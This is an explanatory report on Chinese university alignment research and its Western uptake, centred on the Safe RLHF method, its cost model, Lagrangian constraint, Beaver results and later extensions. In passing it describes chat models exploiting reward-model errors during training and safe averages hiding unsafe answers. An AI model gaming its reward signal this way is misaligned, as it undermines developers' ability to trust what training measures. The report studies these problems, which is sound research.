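# Chinese university alignment research and its uptake by Western labs

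## The research groups, the basic methods and what counts as uptake

AI alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. For chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens after the main training run, when developers teach a model which answers people prefer and which requests to refuse. American and British companies developed most of the early methods. Since 2023, groups at four Chinese universities have added many training methods, datasets of human judgements, scoring models and safety tests, much of it free to download. The universities are Peking and Tsinghua in Beijing, and Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in Shanghai.

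It can be hard to tell whether Western labs (companies, institutes and university groups in North America, Europe or Australia) use this work. Downloading a dataset leaves no public record unless the user mentions it, and some labs describe their training in full while others describe almost none of it.

### The groups

Yaodong Yang leads the PKU-Alignment team at Peking University. Yang studied at Imperial College London and University College London and has taught at King's College London, according to Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*. The team seems to have started in reinforcement learning, the training of software agents by trial and error. Three of the four projects it features on the code-sharing site GitHub are general tools for keeping such agents within safety limits. The fourth, Safe RLHF, concerns language models and trains one model to score helpfulness and another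 to score harm.

Tsinghua has two relevant groups. The older, THUNLP, dates from the 1970s and began with Chinese text processing. WantWords' *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University* lists Maosong Sun as its principal investigator, alongside Yang Liu and Zhiyuan Liu. THUNLP researchers helped create UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Western developers of open models adopted early. The other group, Minlie Huang's Conversational AI group (CoAI), worked on dialogue systems and text generation before turning to safety, and still lists both in its *Research Interests*. In 2026 Zhexin Zhang, Huang and colleagues published an empirical study of how to make reasoning models safer.

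The Fudan natural-language group became widely known in early 2023 through MOSS, a chatbot developed under Xipeng Qiu. SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) reported that MOSS drew enough visitors in its first week to crash its server. Alignment researchers know the group better for a follow-up project, *MOSS-RLHF*, in which Zheng, Dou and colleagues tried to make training on human preferences stable enough for ordinary research teams. Pengfei Liu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Pengfei Liu*), leads the Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (GAIR) there.

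Identifying the groups by university is less accurate for the newest papers than for those from 2023 and 2024. GAIR now describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institution (SII), "with joint effort from SJTU". Qiu's team, OpenMOSS, is also part of SII and works with Fudan and a company, MOSI Intelligence.

### How a chat model learns from preferences

A language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

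Supervised fine-tuning fixes that. Developers collect prompts with good answers and keep training the model to predict the next token, but count only its errors on the answers. About 10,000 such examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard.

Developers gather preference data to teach a model which of two passable answers is better, because imitating good answers does not teach this. The model writes two answers to one prompt, and a person, or now often another model, marks the better one. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

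A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r$, for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

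If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. In the second case, the training step changes the scores more, raising B's relative to A's.

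Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, because only the gap counts. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and nobody can read off from it whether an answer is good or merely better than another bad one. (The harm score in Safe RLHF departs from the standard recipe here: its designers fixed zero as the line between safe and unsafe.)

Next comes reinforcement learning. The chat model, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this process tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

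$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began.

The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. PPO uses an additional network to estimate how well an answer should score, then compares the estimate with the actual score. Tokens in answers that beat the estimate become more likely, and tokens in other answers become less likely. PPO also clips each update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, moving it further in the same direction brings no extra gain in that round. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human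 Feedback* (2026) explains these conservative updates as a way to counter noise in the estimates. PPO takes a lot of computing power and is hard to keep stable. A standard setup runs four large networks at once (the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the estimator), which helps explain why the Fudan team devoted a whole technical report to stability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, is a shortcut through the algebra. The objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turn that equation round, and the reward becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and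 what remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket has to equal 10 to give the 73 percent in the earlier example, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. That is a small shift per token when answers are hundreds of tokens long. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same derivation but presents the match between the two methods as depending on an unstated assumption.

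DPO requires little, which matters for uptake. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes it as simpler because it bypasses the reward model, and its basic form also needs no new answers from the model during training. Anyone with a fine-tuned model and a file of preference pairs can run it, so free preference datasets became valuable to publish. By Lambert's account, DPO caught on in late 2023 with two open models, Zephyr-Beta from the model-sharing company Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle.

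Developers now run many rounds of training and use a growing share of the computation for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Preference training is still one part of the process.

### Four levels of uptake

"Western labs use Chinese alignment research" can mean several things, and each needs its own proof. From weakest to strongest:

1. **Citation.** A reference in a Western lab's paper proves that its authors knew of the work and thought it worth listing.
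2. **Use as a test or baseline.** Proof is a published result in which a Western lab runs its own model on a Chinese test, or compares its own method with a Chinese one.
3. **Reuse of data.** Proof is a training-data list, dataset description or configuration file that names the Chinese dataset as an ingredient.
4. **Adoption of the method.** Proof is a training recipe or code that follows the Chinese procedure and credits it, ideally for a model that the lab went on to release.

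A lab that trains with DPO on UltraFeedback reuses Chinese data with an American method, so it reaches the third level but not the fourth. Adoption is the easiest level to claim wrongly. Two groups that both start from InstructGPT may well arrive at similar refinements on their own, so similarity is weak evidence of adoption unless the lab credits the earlier work.

The Safe RLHF code has about 1,600 stars on GitHub, and users have copied it into their own accounts 133 times. These totals show interest, but they cannot establish uptake by Western labs because they do not distinguish users at frontier companies from students in Shanghai.

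### Universities, companies and joint papers

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish methods and models that Western developers study closely. Lambert calls DeepSeek's account of its R1 model the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. In the same book, Lambert credits the phone maker Xiaomi with the first report on a now popular way of merging several specialist models into one, and names Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models with a similar recipe. Counting this company work as evidence of uptake for the university alignment groups would make their influence look much larger than the record supports.

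In practice the line between the two is blurry. Yang is also chief scientist for language-model safety at a research institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and took a leading role in aligning a company's model, Baichuan2, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*. Huang has worked with Tencent and Baidu but also with Microsoft and Google, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Minlie Huang* (2025).

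A workable rule for joint papers comes from *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks safety research. The report credits each paper to the groups of its "anchor" authors, the last two or three names listed, who probably guided the work. By that rule, the dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) belongs with Peking University, because Yang is the last of the paper's thirteen authors. If the anchor authors work for a company, the paper is company research, even when Tsinghua students did much of the work. If they come from both a Chinese university and a Western lab, the paper is a collaboration, and only use by a third lab counts as uptake, because the Western partner would be using its own work.

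The rule is rough because it relies on a name-order convention that not every team follows, and it cannot place everyone. Concordia AI's list of key Chinese groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which has an American owner. Its map of those groups left out ByteDance's, because researchers in the United States had done that Chinese company's safety work. Neither would be a clear example of a Western lab taking up Chinese university research. The list also dates from May 2024, and Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition in July 2026.

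### What outsiders can see

Open-model groups such as Ai2 and Hugging Face publish their training recipes along with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The fullest example in Lambert's book is Ai2's Tülu 3, from 2024, which used roughly a million examples for fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for the final reinforcement learning. All of this data is open, so anyone can check whether it includes a particular Chinese dataset.

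OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, allow no such check. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and companies tended to score poorly on training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" on this subject.

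A company can release a model's weights without releasing its training recipe. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies that publish weights as a group outscored the eight that do not, but DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and Meta were all in the bottom half. The index does not cover Ai2 or Hugging Face, so the evidence for their openness has to come from the recipes themselves.

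How much a missing mention counts as evidence therefore depends on how reliably the lab names the datasets it uses. In an invented example, there is a one-in-five chance, before anyone looks, that a lab trained on a particular Chinese dataset. If the lab would name the dataset 95 times in 100 when it had used it, finding no mention cuts that chance to about 1 percent. If it would name it only 5 times in 100, the chance falls only to 19 percent. Ai2 is close to the first kind of lab and OpenAI to the second.

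Lambert notes that open groups often could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on human preference data. This gave them a strong reason to use good free data, whereas frontier companies can buy their own. Visible reuse is heavy among open groups and almost absent among frontier companies, probably partly because frontier companies are secretive and partly because they have less need for free data. The training record alone is not enough to separate these two explanations. Frontier companies still publish research papers with reference lists, so outsiders can observe their uptake best through citation, the weakest of the four levels.

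## Safe RLHF: how the cost model works and what its authors measured

Safe RLHF changes standard RLHF in two ways. Annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, and training makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm of its answers under a limit. Yaodong Yang's team at Peking University released a first version in October 2023. Dai, Pan and colleagues published the final version as *Safe RLHF* (2024), which earned a spotlight at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

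### One label for two questions

In standard RLHF, annotators give a single verdict on which answer is better. This is a problem when a user asks for something harmful. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help becoming a serial killer. One answer refuses, and the other starts to lay out a plan. The refusal is safer, but the plan follows the instruction more fully.

Annotators will resolve the conflict between helpfulness and caution in different ways, and the label does not record how. A reward model trained on such labels learns a blend of the two that nobody chose. Developers who later want a little more caution cannot adjust it separately, and if they push too far, the model becomes safe but useless because it refuses everything.

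The team took its labelling procedure from a sister project, the dataset Ji, Liu and colleagues described in *BeaverTails* (2023). An annotator first checks a question and its answer together against 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. The answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk of any of them. The annotator then ranks several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Clear instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high on both. An answer labelled safe in the first stage always ranks as less harmful than one labelled unsafe.

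Annotators at first had trouble understanding why they should ignore harm when rating helpfulness, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. A local data company tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90 percent of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the labels.

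To test whether separate labels helped, Dai and colleagues had annotators label the first round's answers again with one overall preference. Annotators agreed on 61.65 percent of these overall judgements, against 69.00 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety. The researchers' approval rate in spot checks also fell, from at least 90 percent with separate labels to below 80 percent with the single label. The gain from separate labels is bigger than it looks, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Agreement was 19 points above chance for helpfulness and less than 12 points above chance for the single label.

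But the gain may not carry over to other data. In the larger version of BeaverTails, where about three annotators judged each answer, agreement was 62.39 percent on helpfulness and 60.91 percent on harmlessness, about the same as for the single label. Because the samples differ, this makes the earlier result less certain but does not overturn it. Annotators agreed far more often (81.68 percent) on whether an answer was safe at all, a judgement the cost model relies on heavily.

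### A harm score with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$, with the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss is not enough for harm. As the team points out in its conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024), deciding whether a chat model is safe requires a threshold, which ordinary preference scores lack.

The cost model, $C$, gives each answer a number that rises with harm. Its designers wanted unsafe answers to score above zero and safe answers below it, so they added two terms to the usual loss:

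$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma(C_h - C_l)\; -\; \log\sigma(s_h\,C_h)\; -\; \log\sigma(s_l\,C_l)$$

Here $C_h$ is the cost of the answer the annotator ranked as more harmful, and $C_l$ is the cost of the less harmful one. Each answer's safety label $s$ is $+1$ if the annotator called it unsafe and $-1$ if safe. The term with $C_h - C_l$ is the usual comparison loss, except that the "winner" is now the more harmful answer.

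The two added terms compare each real answer with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling a real answer unsafe is equivalent to ranking it as more harmful than the border answer. If the real answer's cost is $C$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that ranking a probability of $\sigma(C - 0) = \sigma(C)$. A safe label is equivalent to the opposite ranking, which has probability $\sigma(-C)$. Nobody needs to write the border answer, because only its cost enters the formula. The safety labels therefore act as extra comparisons of the kind the model was already learning from.

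The table shows the loss for a pair in which the unsafe answer has a cost of 1.2 and the safe one a cost of −0.8, and the loss for the same pair after both costs rise by 5.

| Part of the loss | Costs 1.2 and −0.8 | Costs 6.2 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two answers (gap of 2) | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Safety label of the unsafe answer | 0.263 | 0.002 |
| Safety label of the safe answer | 0.371 | 4.215 |
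| Total | 0.761 | 4.344 |

The comparison part is the same in both columns because the gap is 2 in each. Under an ordinary reward model, which has no safety labels, the two columns would be equally good. With the labels, the right-hand column is much worse because the model has given a safe answer a strongly positive cost, which training will pull down. In the left-hand column all three parts are small, and the safe answer contributes the most because its cost is closest to zero.

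The safety labels are also useful when both answers are safe or both are unsafe. In the first round, 13,687 of about 31,300 labelled pairs contained two unsafe answers. Comparisons alone would have trained the cost model only to identify which of the two was worse. The added loss terms also push both costs above zero.

Dai and colleagues tested the effect of the added terms by training an ordinary preference model without them on the first round's harm rankings. It put 69.5 percent of test pairs in the annotators' order, but with zero as the cut-off, its scores matched only 55.4 percent of the safety labels, little better than chance. Moving the cut-off would not have helped, because the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped too much. The full cost model ordered 74.47 percent of pairs correctly and matched 95.62 percent of safety labels, so training on the labels seems to have improved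 the ranking too.

The cost model's accuracy on the safety labels dropped to about 85 percent in the next two rounds. By round three, about 89 percent of the answers in the labelled pairs were safe, so a rule that called every answer safe would have been about as accurate. The first-round figure is stronger evidence for the design because that round's data was split almost evenly between safe and unsafe answers.

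### From a score to a limit

The team's real goal was the highest possible reward with a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every answer a model might write. Dai and colleagues therefore settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R = \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

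Here $\theta$ is the chat model's weights and $d$ is a safety margin. In the first round $d$ was 0, so the average cost had to fall to zero. In the later rounds $d$ was 3, so the average had to fall to −3. The cost model estimates that a single answer with a cost of −3 has a 95 percent probability of being less harmful than the border answer.

To train under a limit, the team used a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It replaces the limit with a price on harm, the multiplier $\lambda$, and solves

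$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R + \lambda J_C\right]$$

Suppose a change in the model's behaviour adds 3 points of reward and 1 point of cost. If cost has a weight of 2, the change is worth making, with a net gain of 1. Raising the weight to 4 turns that into a net loss of 1, so training steers the model away from the change.

Training alternates between the two parts. PPO updates the chat model at the current price, and then the price moves according to how far the recent average cost is from the limit:

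$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

The step size $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the first round, and $\lambda$, the weight on cost, started at 1. If the model's recent answers have an average cost of 2, they exceed the limit by 2, and $\lambda$ rises to $e^{0.02}$, or 1.020. If the average cost stayed at 2, $\lambda$ would double in about 25 steps, growing faster over time because each step is proportional to $\lambda$.

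Now suppose that training has brought the average cost down to −2 while the Lagrange multiplier is 2. The average is well below the limit, so the multiplier drops to 1.92 and helpfulness counts for a little more in the next update. The multiplier changes slowly when it is small, and it can never reach zero because the rule updates its logarithm. Under the settings of round two, the same average of −2 would miss the stricter limit by 1, and a multiplier of 0.5 would rise to 0.510.

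Safe RLHF also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost. The weights on reward and cost then add up to one. They are equal when $\lambda$ is 1, and cost gets 80 percent when $\lambda$ is 4. This keeps a large $\lambda$ from making the updates huge. The penalty for drifting from the starting model enters both the reward and the cost, so its strength stays the same for any $\lambda$.

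The team chose the margin, the starting penalty weight and the step size by hand, and changed all three after the first round. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, the team's own software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that such methods are sensitive to these choices. If the starting weight or step size is too high, the reward suffers, and if it is too low, the system may break its limit.

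Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost. The two can keep oscillating instead of settling, which matters because developers deploy the model from the last step of training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still treats stability at that step as an open problem for practical algorithms. It proposes a modified update and proves that the final model ends up near the best one.

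### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model they rebuilt from Meta's LLaMA and Stanford's instruction data. The model was small enough for them to run the entire procedure, and it gave harmful answers to roughly half of the test prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement.

In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then the chat model. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model with their own prompts (red teaming) and added the ones that worked to the next round. When asked for an ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused to name one but then discussed knives and guns. It also wrote a Python program that judges government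 officials by race when asked for one. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

The mix of prompts changed as the model improved. In round one, 3,491 of about 5,300 were safety-related prompts that the model still handled badly. By round three, only 942 of about 5,550 were of that kind, and 636 came from red teaming.

Each round took about three weeks of labelling and checking, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. Dai and colleagues estimated the total cost at about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for computing equipment. A well-funded university team could afford that much annotation, but most others could not. The researchers released their data and code, so other groups could avoid much of the expense.

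Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers on the test set to be harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. The team also had humans and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compare the models' answers in pairs. It converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The last column converts each gain in rating into the share of comparisons that Beaver-v3 should win against Alpaca-7B on the usual Elo scale.

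| Quality | Judge | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Humans | +363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | +237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268.31 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 ratings almost consistent. That is fair for harmlessness, but the human ratings show a much larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4's do. Both sets of ratings show that the model improved on both qualities, which matters because it is easy to make a model safer by letting it refuse more.

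The team built its own test set because it found no existing one that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. The set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that had not been used in training, and a tenth of the red-team prompts. The project's crowdworkers judged which answers were harmful, using the same definition that had guided the training labels. The 2.45 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the method teaches a model its annotators' standard. It is weaker evidence about harm as other people would define it, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 70 annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. Because the test set was built largely around harmful requests, the helpfulness gain is little evidence of better help with code or mathematics.

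Another weakness of the GPT-4 ratings is that the instructions for judging harmlessness told GPT-4 to give higher scores to answers that follow the user's instructions, and said that an already safe answer should try to offer more helpful information. This brings back some of the mixing of helpfulness and harmlessness that separate annotation was meant to remove. Beaver-v3's harmlessness score from GPT-4 probably reflects its helpfulness in part, so the human safety labels deserve more weight.

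### Does the extra machinery earn its place?

A simpler approach keeps the separate reward and cost models but trains the model to maximise $R - \nu C$, where $\nu$ is a fixed weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues tried seven values of $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. At 0.5 and below, the model became more helpful but less safe, and at 5 and above the reverse happened. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these still did worse than Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, according to the 2023 preprint of *Safe RLHF*.

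Safe RLHF argues that a fixed weight on the cost model's score keeps rewarding lower scores even after the language model has become safe, while the multiplier falls and lets training focus on helpfulness. This is plausible for the course of training. But a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would define the same trade-off at the end, so a well-chosen weight should come close to the same result. Such a weight might lie between 2 and 5, where none of the seven tested values fell. The experiment supports the claim that the multiplier saves developers a search for the right weight, but it is harder to conclude that no fixed weight could match it.

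Another simplification is to drop the harm rankings and use a plain safety classifier as the cost signal. Dai and colleagues found that this improved harmlessness far less. Their paper shows the result only as a chart, but Ji and colleagues give numbers for a closely related test in which 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm, supplied the cost. GPT-4 compared each trained model with Alpaca-7B:

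| Training method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Multiplier, cost from the highest of 14 classifier scores | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Multiplier, cost from the average of 14 classifier scores | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| Standard PPO, single overall label | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Standard PPO, older public preference data from Anthropic | 64.93% | 66.21% |

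Both classifier versions used the multiplier but were less harmless than standard PPO with a single label. The multiplier evidently helps little when the cost signal is poor. Ji and colleagues suggest that counting harm categories is a bad way to judge severity, because an answer that falls under several need not be worse than an answer that falls under one. A classifier also learns only whether an answer is unsafe, whereas the cost model learns from rankings which of two unsafe answers is worse. Training can then reward the language model for less harmful answers even when they are still unsafe.

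Selection could have biased these comparisons. To stop training before a chat model began to exploit the scoring models' errors, Dai and colleagues compared versions from different points in training and ran the full evaluation only on promising ones. They say they did this for every method, which reduces the risk that it favoured their own.

### What an average can hide

The authors list several limitations. The method handled only single questions and answers, so the results don't cover users who work towards a harmful request over several turns. Meta had not released LLaMA's original training text, so the team had to use Stanford's much smaller instruction set to keep the model's general language skills from eroding. They also lacked a large collection of high-quality example answers, and they did not add filters for the model's inputs or outputs, which they thought a real system should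 have.

The base model was already dated when the first version of the paper came out, because Meta had by then released Llama 2. In 2026 a model of this size and generation is far from the frontier, and the results do not establish how the method would work on a much more capable one. Researchers still use the scoring models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a tiny language model with the reward and cost models that the Peking team built from all three rounds of data.

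A deeper problem is that the limit applies to the average cost of a model's answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe. They use the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones. The stricter limit of −3 from the later Beaver rounds would rule out this pair but allow one with costs of −12 and 5.

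Peng and colleagues, of ShanghaiTech University, the Chinese company SenseTime and Washington State University, also showed the effect in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it further with the limit on average cost did not make it safer. When they instead penalised each unsafe answer by its own cost and gave no credit for safe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

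Beaver-v3 gave harmful answers 2.45 percent of the time, which suggests that the margin of 3 and the repeated rounds of red teaming had most of the effect of a stricter rule, at least on the team's own prompts. But the training objective did not require this outcome, and a model could meet the same average limit while still giving a rare and very harmful kind of answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. Later variants have replaced the average with a high-confidence bound or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original multiplier rule and extends the method to models that also take images.

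## Independent tests and extensions of Safe RLHF

In seven papers, other teams retrained models with Safe RLHF or changed part of it. Five of the papers come from American universities. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) at Tulane University replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) at the New Jersey Institute of Technology replaced both the cost model and the multiplier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. One of their co-authors works in Kolkata, India.

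The other three American papers come from one laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, written with a researcher at Japanese-owned Sony AI, introduced HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test of the finished model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrained the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduced LARA, which applies the trade-off while a model is answering, without changing its weights.

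The remaining two papers are not Western. Peng and colleagues' paper on rectified policy optimization (RePO) has one author in the United States and six in China. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes from LG AI Research in South Korea, though one author also has a post at the University of Illinois Chicago. Western uptake in this group is therefore limited to three academic teams. All three built on the method, but they worked with small models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

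### Results in other hands

None of these teams repeated Peking's three rounds of annotation and training, but they found that Safe RLHF makes a model much safer than supervised fine-tuning alone. Chittepu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, and the share of answers that their cost model scored as safe rose from 55 to 93 percent. They also tested the model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the Safe RLHF model less harmful than its starting point on 68.1 percent of these prompts and more harmful on 11.5 percent.

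The LARA paper compared Safe RLHF with SafeDPO and several methods that steer a finished model, using 1,024 prompts and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, whether judged by Peking's Beaver scoring models or by GPT-4o-mini. The team was presenting a rival method, so it had no reason to favor Safe RLHF.

The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about AI judges. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated answers largely on general quality, and other results that rely on GPT models as judges may have the same problem.

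The Massachusetts team also trained its cost model on harm rankings alone, without the safety labels that make zero the border between safe and unsafe. The Peking researchers had tested such a model and found that zero was a poor cut-off. The rise from 55 to 93 percent therefore shows that costs fell a great deal, but the cut-off used to calculate it is arbitrary. The HarmBench result does not have this weakness, because GPT-4o-mini compared the answers directly.

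Outside tests are less favourable on helpfulness. Peng and colleagues found that Safe RLHF slightly lowered the average reward on both models they tried. Liu and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.39 for Beaver-v1, Peking's first-round model, against 1.78 for a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This second comparison is imprecise because Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B and the other model from Llama 2.

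### Unsafe answers under a safe average

RePO answers the main criticism of Safe RLHF, that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, by counting only costs above zero:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C(x,y),0)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the earlier example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5, the first now counts as 0 and the second as 5, so the average violation is 2.5 and training continues to penalize it. The weight $\lambda$ also now rises, up to a cap, as long as any answers are unsafe, and it never falls.

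Peng and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, using training prompts from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The first Beaver reward and cost models scored responses both during training and on the dataset's test prompts. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 of those test prompts and to several outside collections of safety prompts. The other baseline, SACPO, uses DPO in two stages, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

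| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
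| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

With Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average cost to −6.92, well under zero, but 23 percent of the answers were still unsafe, which is good evidence for the criticism. RePO reduced the share to under 9 percent. The same cost model was used for both training and grading, which probably makes all the trained models look safer than they are. GPT-4 also rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF, but it rated about 30 percent of RePO's answers unsafe.

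Constrained DPO shows that keeping the average cost within the limit does not guarantee that individual answers are safe. One version that Liu and colleagues trained had an average cost of −0.58, below the limit of zero, but the reported spread of its costs was 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, close to half of the answers would have been unsafe.

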